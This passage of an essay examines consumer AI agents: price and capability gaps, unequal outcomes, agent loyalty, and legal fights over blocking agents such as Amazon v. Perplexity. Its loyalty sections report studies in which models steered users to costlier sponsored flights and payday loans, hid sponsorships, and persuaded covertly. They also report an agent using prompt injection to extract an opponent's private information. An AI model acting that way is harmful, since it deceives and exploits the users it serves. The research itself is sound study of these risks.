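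Older capabilities get cheaper quickly. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, now costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier, roughly a threefold fall every year. But prices can also rise, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek more than doubled what it charges for output in August 2026. Subscriptions can also buy less work at the same price. Barlow's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (2026) reports that paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster after OpenAI corrected a billing mistake.

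### Models anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. This lets an independent company build a consumer agent without depending on Google or OpenAI.

Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The current leader, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

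Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the 8–10 month lag may be closer to what users experience.

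The gap is also wider for some kinds of work. In Mozilla's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several facts in a million-token text, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro scored 41%. An agent searching years of correspondence with an insurer would need that ability, unless it could split the text into smaller batches.

Most households can't run the best open-weight models themselves. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the leader on an index of general ability, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below. Ordinary people are therefore more likely to benefit from open weights through a provider that runs a large model for many users.

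### Data and connections

The advantage that large firms get from their data is harder to measure. An insurer has records of how many past claimants accepted its first offer, while a claimant's agent may have information about only one claim. Firms can also train their agents on such records. Sharp and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which better data improves a firm's agents, which attract more customers, who supply more data.

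AI companies may gain in the same way. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback. Open-weight developers don't see most of what people do with their models.

Sharp and colleagues also stress that access to a model isn't the same as access to a working agent, which needs software around the model and connections to other systems. Mozilla's survey of developers supports this. Open models reached everyday use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17% of developers complained that open models performed too poorly, while 27% named computing costs and 23% named the difficulty of deploying them. Larger companies were better at putting closed models into use, but size made little difference with open ones. Mozilla attributes this to a lack of tools rather than a lack of money.

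Developers' difficulties with open models also vary by region. In North America, 21% reported no major challenges, compared with 5% in South Asia and 4% in South America. These figures cover developers, not consumers. Sharp and colleagues say that ChatGPT use has grown quickly in low- and middle-income countries, but the spread of agents remains largely unmeasured. Some differences in use will reflect choice, since many people don't want to hand decisions to an agent.

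### When a few months' lag matters

Suppose twenty shops sell the same washing machine and the lowest price, including delivery, is $410. Once an agent can reliably read and compare all twenty offers, a better agent can't find a lower price. If paid agents could do this in January and free ones in May, paying users had an advantage for only four months.

Haggling has no such ceiling, because the result depends on the other side's agent. If capability rises by g points a month and one side is always L months behind, the gap in points is

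g × L

This gap stays the same however good both agents become, and it grows if progress speeds up. The same lag can also be expressed in the length of task an agent can finish. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can then handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. That hardly matters for a refund form that takes a person an hour, because both models can finish it.

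Liang and Xu matched GPT-5.2 against GPT-5 mini in negotiations. GPT-5.2 scores about 8 points higher on Epoch AI's index, the same as the average gap between closed and open models this year. Using the weaker model reduced a side's share of the gain by 2.7 to 14.4 percentage points, or $108 to $576 if there were $4,000 to divide. This is only a rough guide to what the gap between closed and open models might cost a negotiator, because the index measures general ability, not bargaining skill.

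### Equal agents, unequal users

People can also get different results from the same model. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) by having people write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Each person wrote instructions for both a buyer and a seller, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Their bonuses rose with their agents' winnings, so everyone had the same goal.

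When agents haggled over a car on people's behalf, results varied at least as much as when people haggled over the same car themselves, so the agents did not even out the differences between good and bad negotiators. Differences between the instructions accounted for 63% of the variation. People's measured personal characteristics accounted for about 17%, even though the agents knew nothing about the people they represented. Using a better model made little difference, perhaps because detailed instructions left the model fewer decisions to make.

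Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. But the people who do badly with agents may not be those who do badly now. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas, reports that the gender gap seen when people haggled reversed when their agents haggled for them. The experiment also doesn't show that poorer people write worse instructions.

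Better design might reduce the problem. An agent that interviews its user, as Claude did in Project Deal, may depend less on the user's skill than one that needs a full written strategy. Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to matter less as people become able to delegate in ordinary language. According to Bronevetsky's notes, training models specifically to negotiate could also make results depend less on how users phrase their instructions.

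Users would still differ in what they know and how much they depend on their agents. Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer alternatives to rely on agents more, so they would suffer more from mistakes and interruptions. For example, a tenant whose agent reaches its usage limit halfway through an eviction dispute may miss a deadline if they have no lawyer to take over.

### Guaranteeing everyone an agent

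Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, proposes that governments or charities provide basic agents to people who can't afford them, much as courts provide public defenders. He also suggests vouchers that people could spend on an agent of their choice, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers. He would target help at things like healthcare choices, education and democratic decisions, not disputes over garage parking. That would leave out much of the shopping and haggling that agents might help with, although he also proposes giving everyone some computing credit to spend as they like.

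Sharp and colleagues discuss a broader idea called "universal basic agency". On this view, people need an agent whatever their goals in life, so justice requires that everyone has one good enough to be useful. They leave open how good it must be, and whether governments should run an agent themselves or subsidise private ones.

Krier calls the cost "a modest civic outlay". As a rough estimate, a government would spend $600 million a year to provide 10 million people with 100 refund-sized tasks each, at 60 cents a task. Buying them all ChatGPT Plus subscriptions would cost about €2.8 billion a year at the list price. Neither figure includes connecting agents to other systems, helping people use them or correcting their mistakes.

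Krier expects these costs to fall towards zero, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. This argument works for tasks where a more capable agent eventually stops helping. If prices kept falling threefold a year, the same 100 tasks would cost about $200 million after one year. But to match an insurer's agent in a negotiation, the government would have to keep buying newer models, and its costs might not fall at all. A basic agent is therefore easier to guarantee for filling in forms and comparing prices than for bargaining.

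Public provision has other problems. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and make it hard to switch later, and that governments have a mixed record with digital services. Vouchers would let people change providers, but users who can't tell a good agent from a bad one, like most participants in Project Deal, might choose badly. A public model is at least feasible. Mozilla describes how a Swiss public consortium trained one on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Someone would still have to turn such a model into an agent that can deal with a landlord or a tax office.

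Governments could also try to limit the stronger side. Sharp and colleagues mention caps on the power of agents, but warn that these could hold back innovation. Pattison and colleagues discuss credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability, though they doubt there is an easy solution. Such credentials might work in a second-hand market, where a buyer can choose among many sellers. But a tenant with one landlord can't insist on facing a weaker agent, and the landlord has no reason to use one unless the law requires it.

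## Whether an agent stays loyal to its user

A capable agent can still let its user down. The agent's provider can use it for steering, which means guiding users towards options that pay the provider rather than those that suit them best. The other side in a deal can manipulate the agent, or the agent can misunderstand what its user wants. In each case the user may overpay for a flight, but the remedies differ. A ban on hidden commissions, for example, does nothing for an agent that misunderstood its instructions.

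### Who pays for the agent

A platform-provided agent, such as the assistant on a shop's website, is usually free because the shop expects extra sales to cover its cost. Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't (Owens and Law, 2026, *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*). People planning a big shop may be more likely to ask for help, so the difference doesn't prove that Sparky steers shoppers into spending more. But Walmart has no reason to want an assistant that discourages purchases.

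The provider of a user-controlled agent can charge a subscription instead, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. If a user pays $20 a month for an agent that spends $1,000 a month on the user's behalf, a 5% commission from sellers would bring the provider another $50, more than twice the subscription.

Some assistants already have both kinds of income. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to Goodie, a marketing company, the adverts sit below the answer, and OpenAI promises "answer independence". *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that a more capable model understands better what a user needs, and that this also provides better information for matching adverts.

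### When the provider steers

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what 23 models do when the company running them and the user want different things. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site, with instructions that encouraged but didn't require it to favour sponsoring airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

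Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. In another test, users asked for a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. When the models suggested a sponsored alternative, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%.

Newer models have replaced these, so the exact rates are out of date. The experiment shows that a company could get many models to steer customers just by suggesting it, but not that any real booking site gives such instructions.

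The models steered users who seemed well off more often (64%) than users who seemed poor (49%). This is how personalised pricing works, with the assistant guessing who can afford to pay more, even if steering poor users less often sounds considerate.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on twelve models and looked for ways users could reduce sponsored recommendations. The best method was to ask the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Across ten open-weight models, this cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1%. For GPT-4o, it cut them from 45% to zero, whereas a company-side instruction to put the customer first cut them only to 26%.

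A user-controlled agent could make this request automatically whenever it dealt with a shop's assistant. But the request works partly because it includes a rule for choosing, and "cheapest acceptable" is a poor rule for a surgeon or a pension. The table also can't include flights that the site never showed the assistant.

The results were worst for people in financial trouble. When Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all 200 conversations with users who described money problems. The open-weight models did so 96% of the time. They counted keywords, so replies that warned against the loans would also have counted, but they found few of these in a sample they checked. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended such loans 71% of the time.

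People don't have to follow a recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether they do by having 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, while others chatted with one of five leading models.

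| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | People who noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | not given |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | not given |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | not given |
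| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

The labels and warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. The models seem to have persuaded people mostly by underselling the other books. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the model added caveats about the alternatives or described them flatly.

The five models Salvi and colleagues tested were about equally persuasive, whereas those tested by Wu and colleagues differed widely. This is probably because Salvi and colleagues explicitly told the models to persuade, while Wu and colleagues left them some choice. A model that does not act on a hint may therefore still follow a direct instruction.

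The harm to readers was probably small. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were about as good as the rest, and people in every group were about equally willing to give up their book for $1. After the researchers revealed the persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Steering harms people more when the sponsored option is worse or more expensive, as it was with the flights.

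A provider can also steer users through the questions its agent asks, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) shows with simulated shoppers. For example, if a platform earns most from a heavy laptop with a long battery life, its assistant might ask how many hours the battery must last but never ask about weight. The user answers honestly, the assistant recommends the best match for that answer, and the user gets a laptop that is too heavy to carry. An auditor who checked only the final ranking would find nothing wrong.

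### When the other side manipulates the agent

An agent with no ties to a seller can still fall for the seller's presentation. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimates how prices, ratings, labels and page position affect an agent's choices. A "Sponsored" label made the agent slightly less likely to choose a product. An "Overall Pick" badge made it far more likely to. Dividing the estimated effect of the badge by that of price shows how much dearer a product with the badge could be and still do as well as one without it. For August 2025, the answer is

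e^(1.897 / 2.190) ≈ 2.4 times the price

By September the figure was about 3. So a marketplace that decides which products get such a badge can influence outside agents as well as its own.

Telling the agent to ignore position and prioritise price reduced the value of the badge to about 4% of the price. However, the agent also gave ratings only about a quarter of their previous weight, so its user might get a cheaper but worse product.

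Some sellers will go further than badges. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes Michelle Vaccaro's study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one negotiation, an agent tried to extract private information from its opponent through prompt injection, planting text that another AI system may mistake for a legitimate instruction. People fall for tricks too, but a trick that works on one copy of an agent may work on every copy.

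Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a free simulation in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, from the first search through to payment. Researchers can use it to test how easily agents can be manipulated.

If a manipulated agent buys something, its user may have to pay. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains that a 1999 model law, which nearly every US state has adopted, makes deals by "electronic agents" binding. Under that law, though, a customer may be able to cancel a mistaken purchase if the shop failed to apply a safeguard they had agreed on, such as a spending limit. A limit that the user sets privately in the agent might prevent the mistake, but it wouldn't give the same right to cancel.

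### When the agent misunderstands

An honest agent that nobody has tricked still has to know what its user wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each gave away a book and sent a Claude agent to trade for another. Each agent learned what its user liked only from a five-minute chat. The employees also ranked ten books themselves. When Anthropic compared these rankings with the agents' guesses, the agents had correctly picked the book their user preferred in 61% of pairs.

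Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, although random guessing would get 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented.

Longer interviews or access to past purchases would help, but they would also give a disloyal agent more information to exploit and a manipulated agent more to reveal. Past purchases can also mislead an agent. The legal scholars Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher warn in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that an agent trained on them could freeze people's tastes. They want every shopping agent to have an off button for when a purchase has personal or political meaning, such as when the user is buying a gift or taking part in a boycott.

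### A duty to put the user first

Lawyers and many financial advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which requires them to put the client's interests first. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that the law should impose the same duty on AI agents that do the work of human agents. Owens and Law give the example of booking a holiday. The agent would have to find the cheapest flight that met the user's criteria, even if another airline paid the agent's provider a bigger kickback.

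Software can't pay damages, so in practice the provider would have to owe the duty of loyalty. Consumer Reports describes an arrangement that would make this clearer, in which the provider runs the agent under its own identity instead of logging in as the user. The provider would then legally be the user's agent and might also owe a duty of reasonable care. Loyalty already rules out steering the user, and the duty of care could cover an agent that falls for obvious tricks or never asks what its user wants.

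Human brokers show why pay alone doesn't guarantee loyalty. A buyer's estate agent who earns 2.5% of the price gets $10,000 on a $400,000 house. Talking the seller down by $20,000 saves the buyer that much but costs the agent $500. The law tries to make up for conflicts like this. Most US states let an estate agent represent both buyer and seller only if both agree, though Owens and Law say it isn't allowed at all. US stockbrokers have to seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

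Unlike human brokers, AI models are not paid. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 how much commission the booking site earned, raising the figure from 1% to 20% hardly changed its recommendations. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 made it recommend the sponsored flight 78–80 percentage points more often. A cap on commissions would therefore work mainly by giving the provider less reason to tell the model to steer users.

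Those instructions are usually written down, which could make disloyalty easier to prove than with a human broker, whose motives a court has to infer. A provider could hide the preference by training it into the model, but an auditor could look for it by sending thousands of paired requests that differ only in which product is sponsored. No single customer could do that, so a fiduciary duty probably needs the independent audits that Hubbard, Bartholomew and Becher also propose.

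One objection is that loyalty is too hard to specify for systems that even their makers don't fully understand. Owens and Law reply that if a company can't ensure its agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to release them. That seems too strict, since the law only requires human brokers to avoid or disclose conflicts and to take reasonable care, and an AI company can do both.

Consent is a bigger problem, because clients can usually agree to a conflict of interest once they know about it. A provider could put that agreement in its terms of service, which almost nobody reads. Lawmakers would have to decide which conflicts users can't consent to.

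They would also have to decide which agents the duty covers. Few people expect a shop assistant to send them to a cheaper shop, and they may not expect it of Sparky either. For agents like this, Hubbard proposes instead making sure users know that the agent works for a company. But people whom Salvi and colleagues warned about promotion were about as likely to choose a sponsored book as people who weren't warned.

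European consumer law also has a gap, because courts decide whether a sales practice is unfair by asking how it would affect an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed, reasonably observant and circumspect". A message that only software reads may not mislead any human. Courts could ask how it would affect an average agent instead, but agents' behaviour depends on their instructions and can change quickly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, for example, the estimated effect of a top-row position on agents' choices nearly doubled between August and September 2025.

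### Agents that fight too hard

An agent could also be too loyal, for example by bullying a private seller or dragging out a dispute that its user would rather settle. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. According to Colliander, the company has considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. It is also weighing how often an agent should check in with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), the report relies on unnamed sources and Anthropic declined to comment.

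Making an agent ruthless may not help its user much. In Project Swap, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Anthropic's cheapest model to Opus helped six times as much. In Vaccaro's negotiations, warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. But a book swap is a friendly setting, and an insurer that wants to close a claim cheaply may not respond to warmth.

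Some of the cooperative agents in Project Swap accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Many of the employees would probably have approved, since they were trading with colleagues. But a tenant might not approve if their agent gave up part of a deposit to be fair to the landlord. A signed mandate would help because it would let the user decide how generous the agent should be.

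Overconfidence can hurt the user as well as the other side. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers say that clients who use AI have unrealistic expectations and second-guess their lawyers' advice, which makes cases harder to settle. Suppose a claim would pay $10,000 if it succeeded, the true chance of winning is 50%, and a trial would cost each side $1,000. The claimant should accept anything above $4,000 and the defendant should pay anything up to $6,000, so both gain by settling between those amounts. If an agent convinces the claimant that the chance is 80%, the claimant will hold out for at least $7,000. The case then goes to trial, and the two sides waste $2,000 between them.

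However, some clients second-guess their lawyers for good reason, and weaker parties often settle for too little. A rule that required only consumers' agents to be fair, and not companies', would make the existing imbalance worse. Rules about honesty are easier to apply to both sides than rules about generosity. American lawyers, for example, may not lie to the other side about important facts, but they may generally bluff about the lowest offer their client would accept. An agent under a similar rule could bargain hard for a tenant without lying about having another flat on offer.

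Lawyers' ethics don't fully carry over to AI agents, because a law firm normally can't represent both sides of a dispute, whereas one AI company may supply the agents for both. In Project Deal, Claude represented every buyer and every seller. Each agent can keep its own user's secrets, but the company that trains them still decides how hard each will push for its user.

### Whether competition rewards loyalty

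Competition may keep agents loyal without much law, because people will drop agents that betray them. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes agents that "work for you" from agents that "work on you", and predicts that companies will have to prove their agents' loyalty to win users. Models seem to differ enough for such competition, since Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight about three times as often as Claude 4.5 Opus.

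But users won't leave over steering they don't notice. In Project Deal, most people couldn't tell that a weaker agent had got them worse prices, and steering may be just as hard to spot. Suppose steering earns a provider $30 a year per user, and each user who leaves costs it $100. Steering then pays unless more than 30% of users notice and leave. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias when the model persuaded openly, and 14.6% when it hid what it was doing.

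Those figures come from a single shopping session. If each user had an independent 14.6% chance of noticing in every session, about 38% would notice within three sessions. That estimate is probably too hopeful, because some people may never notice, and others will stay with an agent that already has a lot of information about them.

Competition could even put honest providers at a disadvantage. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which users trusted an AI less when it disclosed an advert for a product they had asked about. Providers that label their adverts could therefore lose users to providers whose hidden adverts are never detected.

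Independent testers could change this by publishing how often each agent steers, much as Consumer Reports tests cars and washing machines. Maier and colleagues also expect price-comparison services to limit how much a steered customer overpays, as such services did for air fares. The exception is people in financial distress, who may take the first loan an assistant suggests without comparing it with others. Maier and colleagues think safety training is the only control available for them. But a law could also ban payday-loan adverts in chatbots, much as US Senator Edward Markey has proposed banning chatbot advertising to minors.

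## Whether companies can shut agents out

Even a capable, loyal agent can be useless if companies block its access. It needs to see prices to compare them, and it needs to get into an account to cancel a subscription. In the earlier bargaining example, finding a rival offer saved the buyer more than better haggling did, but the buyer loses that saving if the rival's site blocks the agent.

Blocking agents is most tempting for a shop whose customers would still come if they had to shop in person. Suppose a shop makes $20 from each customer who browses in person, partly from adverts, and $12 from each one who sends an agent. Blocking agents makes the shop more money if more than 60% of the customers who used them return to shop for themselves. A small shop can't count on that, but a huge marketplace where people have paid memberships and saved addresses probably can.

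### How companies keep agents out

The mildest barrier is a file called robots.txt, in which many website owners list the automated visitors they don't want. The file is only a request, but well-behaved software obeys it. In August 2025 Amazon added six more AI crawlers to its list, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025).

Companies also use software that detects and blocks automated visitors. Van Loo describes how car-rental companies did this to AutoSlash, which rebooked customers' rentals when prices fell. AutoSlash had to stop offering the service.

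A company can also withdraw access it used to provide. Many companies offer a data feed, called an API, that lets other firms' software read prices or posts directly. PriceZombie used Amazon's feed to advise shoppers on whether to wait for a lower price. Amazon cut off PriceZombie's access after realising that the service showed past prices. PriceZombie reportedly lost 90% of its revenue within days and soon closed. Twitter ended free access for Block Party, an app that let users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet, and the app shut down. Charging for access can therefore shut out a tool as effectively as blocking it, especially if the tool saves each user only a few dollars.

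Companies often ban bots in their terms of service and back up the bans with legal threats. One programmer wrote Unfollow Everything, a tool that cleared a user's Facebook feed with one click. Facebook sent him a letter demanding that he stop. He concluded that fighting would take years of his life, so "it's completely irrelevant that you're right and they're wrong". Companies can also pressure users, as Facebook did when it warned people who used Friendly, an app for filtering their feeds, that it might disable their accounts.

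Similar rules apply to the small firms that sell through a marketplace. In March 2026 Amazon introduced an Agent Policy for sellers' software that lets it restrict an agent's access. Pattison and colleagues report that business software companies have also started blocking agents, which could stop a small firm's agent from reading the firm's own records.

Nobody has counted how many tools have failed because of such barriers. Van Loo's examples are mostly tools that companies noticed and fought. Some similar tools have survived, such as Capital One Shopping, which alerts people on Amazon to better deals elsewhere. But AutoSlash and PriceZombie both saved customers money at the expense of companies they relied on for access, and a good shopping agent would do the same.

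### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When someone asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Before Comet's launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed to use the store. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself as an AI agent, and the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to have it do so.

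Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1980s federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation. A 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, seemed to favour Amazon. The court held that Power Ventures, a start-up that brought people's social media accounts together in one place, broke the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though it had its users' permission. No court had yet applied that reasoning to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

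In March 2026 the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. She found that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The CFAA requires a loss of at least $5,000, and she counted toward that amount the hours Amazon's staff spent building tools to block Comet. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the ban during the appeal, before it took effect.

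On August 4 a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the ban in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). They reasoned that the CFAA applies to the person who accesses a computer, which in this case was the user. The user's browser exchanged data with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent instructions to the Assistant. The judges considered the Assistant a tool, "however advanced". They added that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts must resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's interpretation, ordinary shoppers might have been committing a crime by helping Perplexity access its site.

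Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the judges thought this harm was too abstract. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The judges concluded that a ban would "impair consumer choice".

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

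Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. The complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The evening before the filing, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse's users saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

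### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims, so Perplexity could still lose the case. The decision binds federal courts in nine western states. It does not give anyone a right to use an agent, and it does not prevent Amazon from blocking agents by technical means, as Amazon did with Muse.

Contract law is Amazon's most obvious alternative. In a footnote, the judges wrote that their decision doesn't affect Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. In a similar dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles, hiQ won the argument over hacking law, but LinkedIn later won on its contract claim.

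Customers are the ones who agreed to Amazon's terms, so they might be at risk too. Commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Suing shoppers would be terrible publicity, so closing their accounts is a more realistic threat. Amazon could also argue that Perplexity induced customers to break their contracts.

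More autonomous agents may fall outside the ruling. The judges didn't decide what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to be the one accessing Amazon's servers. Comet runs on the user's computer and acts when the user asks. Another agent might run in its maker's data centre, check prices all night and buy when they fall. The maker's servers would then be contacting Amazon, which looks more like access by the maker. If courts agree, the agents that save people the most effort will have the weakest legal protection.

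Goldman compares the Perplexity case with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with buying software and, as he understands it, helped them run it. He thinks the Perplexity ruling invites courts to examine what each agent maker does for its users. That could produce inconsistent results and high legal costs, which a small agent company may not be able to afford even if it is in the right.

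The judges also left open the possibility of tort claims, such as trespass. In 2000 a court stopped Bidder's Edge, an auction comparison site, from searching eBay with software that generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But Pattison and colleagues note that Intel lost a similar claim in California in 2003 because the emails it complained about hadn't damaged or impaired its servers. One shopper's agent is unlikely to damage or impair a company's servers, though millions of agents might.

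### What companies could lose

Companies have some good reasons to be wary of agents. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency when it blocked Muse. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use saved passwords and payment methods without seeing them, but a shop can't easily check this. If an agent company stored passwords insecurely, one break-in could expose accounts at thousands of shops.

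Shops may also have to pay for agents' mistakes. If someone tricks an agent into buying the wrong thing, the customer may return it or dispute the charge. US law requires card companies to investigate such disputes, and they may withhold payment from the shop in the meantime.

Agents can also be expensive to serve. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. But most AI traffic comes from bots that collect training data. By one estimate, those bots produced 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users at one point in 2025. A company that blocks both because of the load is therefore shutting out shoppers' agents mostly because of other bots' traffic.

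Advertising may be another reason to shut agents out. Perplexity has accused Amazon of trying to protect the "pervasive advertising" it shows to shoppers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Losing adverts would hurt a news site more than a shop, because the shop still makes a sale when an agent buys from it, while the news site may earn nothing. Pattison and colleagues suggest that publishers could charge agents small fees to read articles, since an agent can decide whether a page is worth two cents without asking its user.

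Amazon argues more broadly that a business should be able to choose who sells on its behalf. It compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app's own driver brings the food to the customer, so the restaurant may get blamed if it arrives cold. But when an agent orders from Amazon, Amazon still handles the order as usual.

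Some companies also use legitimate concerns as pretexts. According to Van Loo, internal memos showed that Facebook had tried to block competitors while claiming to protect privacy. Courts and regulators therefore need a way to test a company's explanation.

### When a company may refuse an agent

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for deciding whether companies can shut agents out. Under one of these, *delegation*, anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. They compare the agent to someone who makes medical decisions for an incapacitated patient, since blocking that person also blocks the patient.

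A company might argue that it can forbid agents just as it can already forbid customers to share an account with a friend. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for their own account, whereas an agent would never have been a customer. That is a fair answer for the agent itself, but its provider may want access for its own reasons, such as collecting training data. Pattison and colleagues would say this goes beyond what the user authorised, so a company could block it.

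*Transparency* would require companies to disclose which agents they restrict and why, and agents to identify themselves and show that a user had authorised them. On sites that people can visit anonymously, an agent could prove its authorisation without naming its user.

Under *proportional restriction*, companies could restrict agents only if they were addressing a concrete risk. The restriction would have to reduce that risk, do more good than harm, and be used only where no milder measure would be enough. Fraud, server load and other people's privacy could be good reasons. So could protecting places meant for humans, such as support groups. Keeping customers locked in would not be a good reason. Protecting advertising probably wouldn't be either, because people are already allowed to use ad blockers.

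By this standard, Amazon's worry about passwords might justify requiring agents to log in more safely, and heavy traffic might justify a limit or a fee. Neither would justify a total ban if those measures worked. Amazon's objection that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages is a weak reason to stop a customer who would rather use an agent.

The principles work only if they are adopted together. Perplexity had little reason to label its Assistant if the label would get it blocked. But without labels, Amazon can't tell a shopper's agent from a bot copying its catalogue. Labels also make it easier for a shop to charge people with agents a different price. A law that made agents identify themselves but let companies block them at will could leave users worse off than they are now.

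### How banks had to open up

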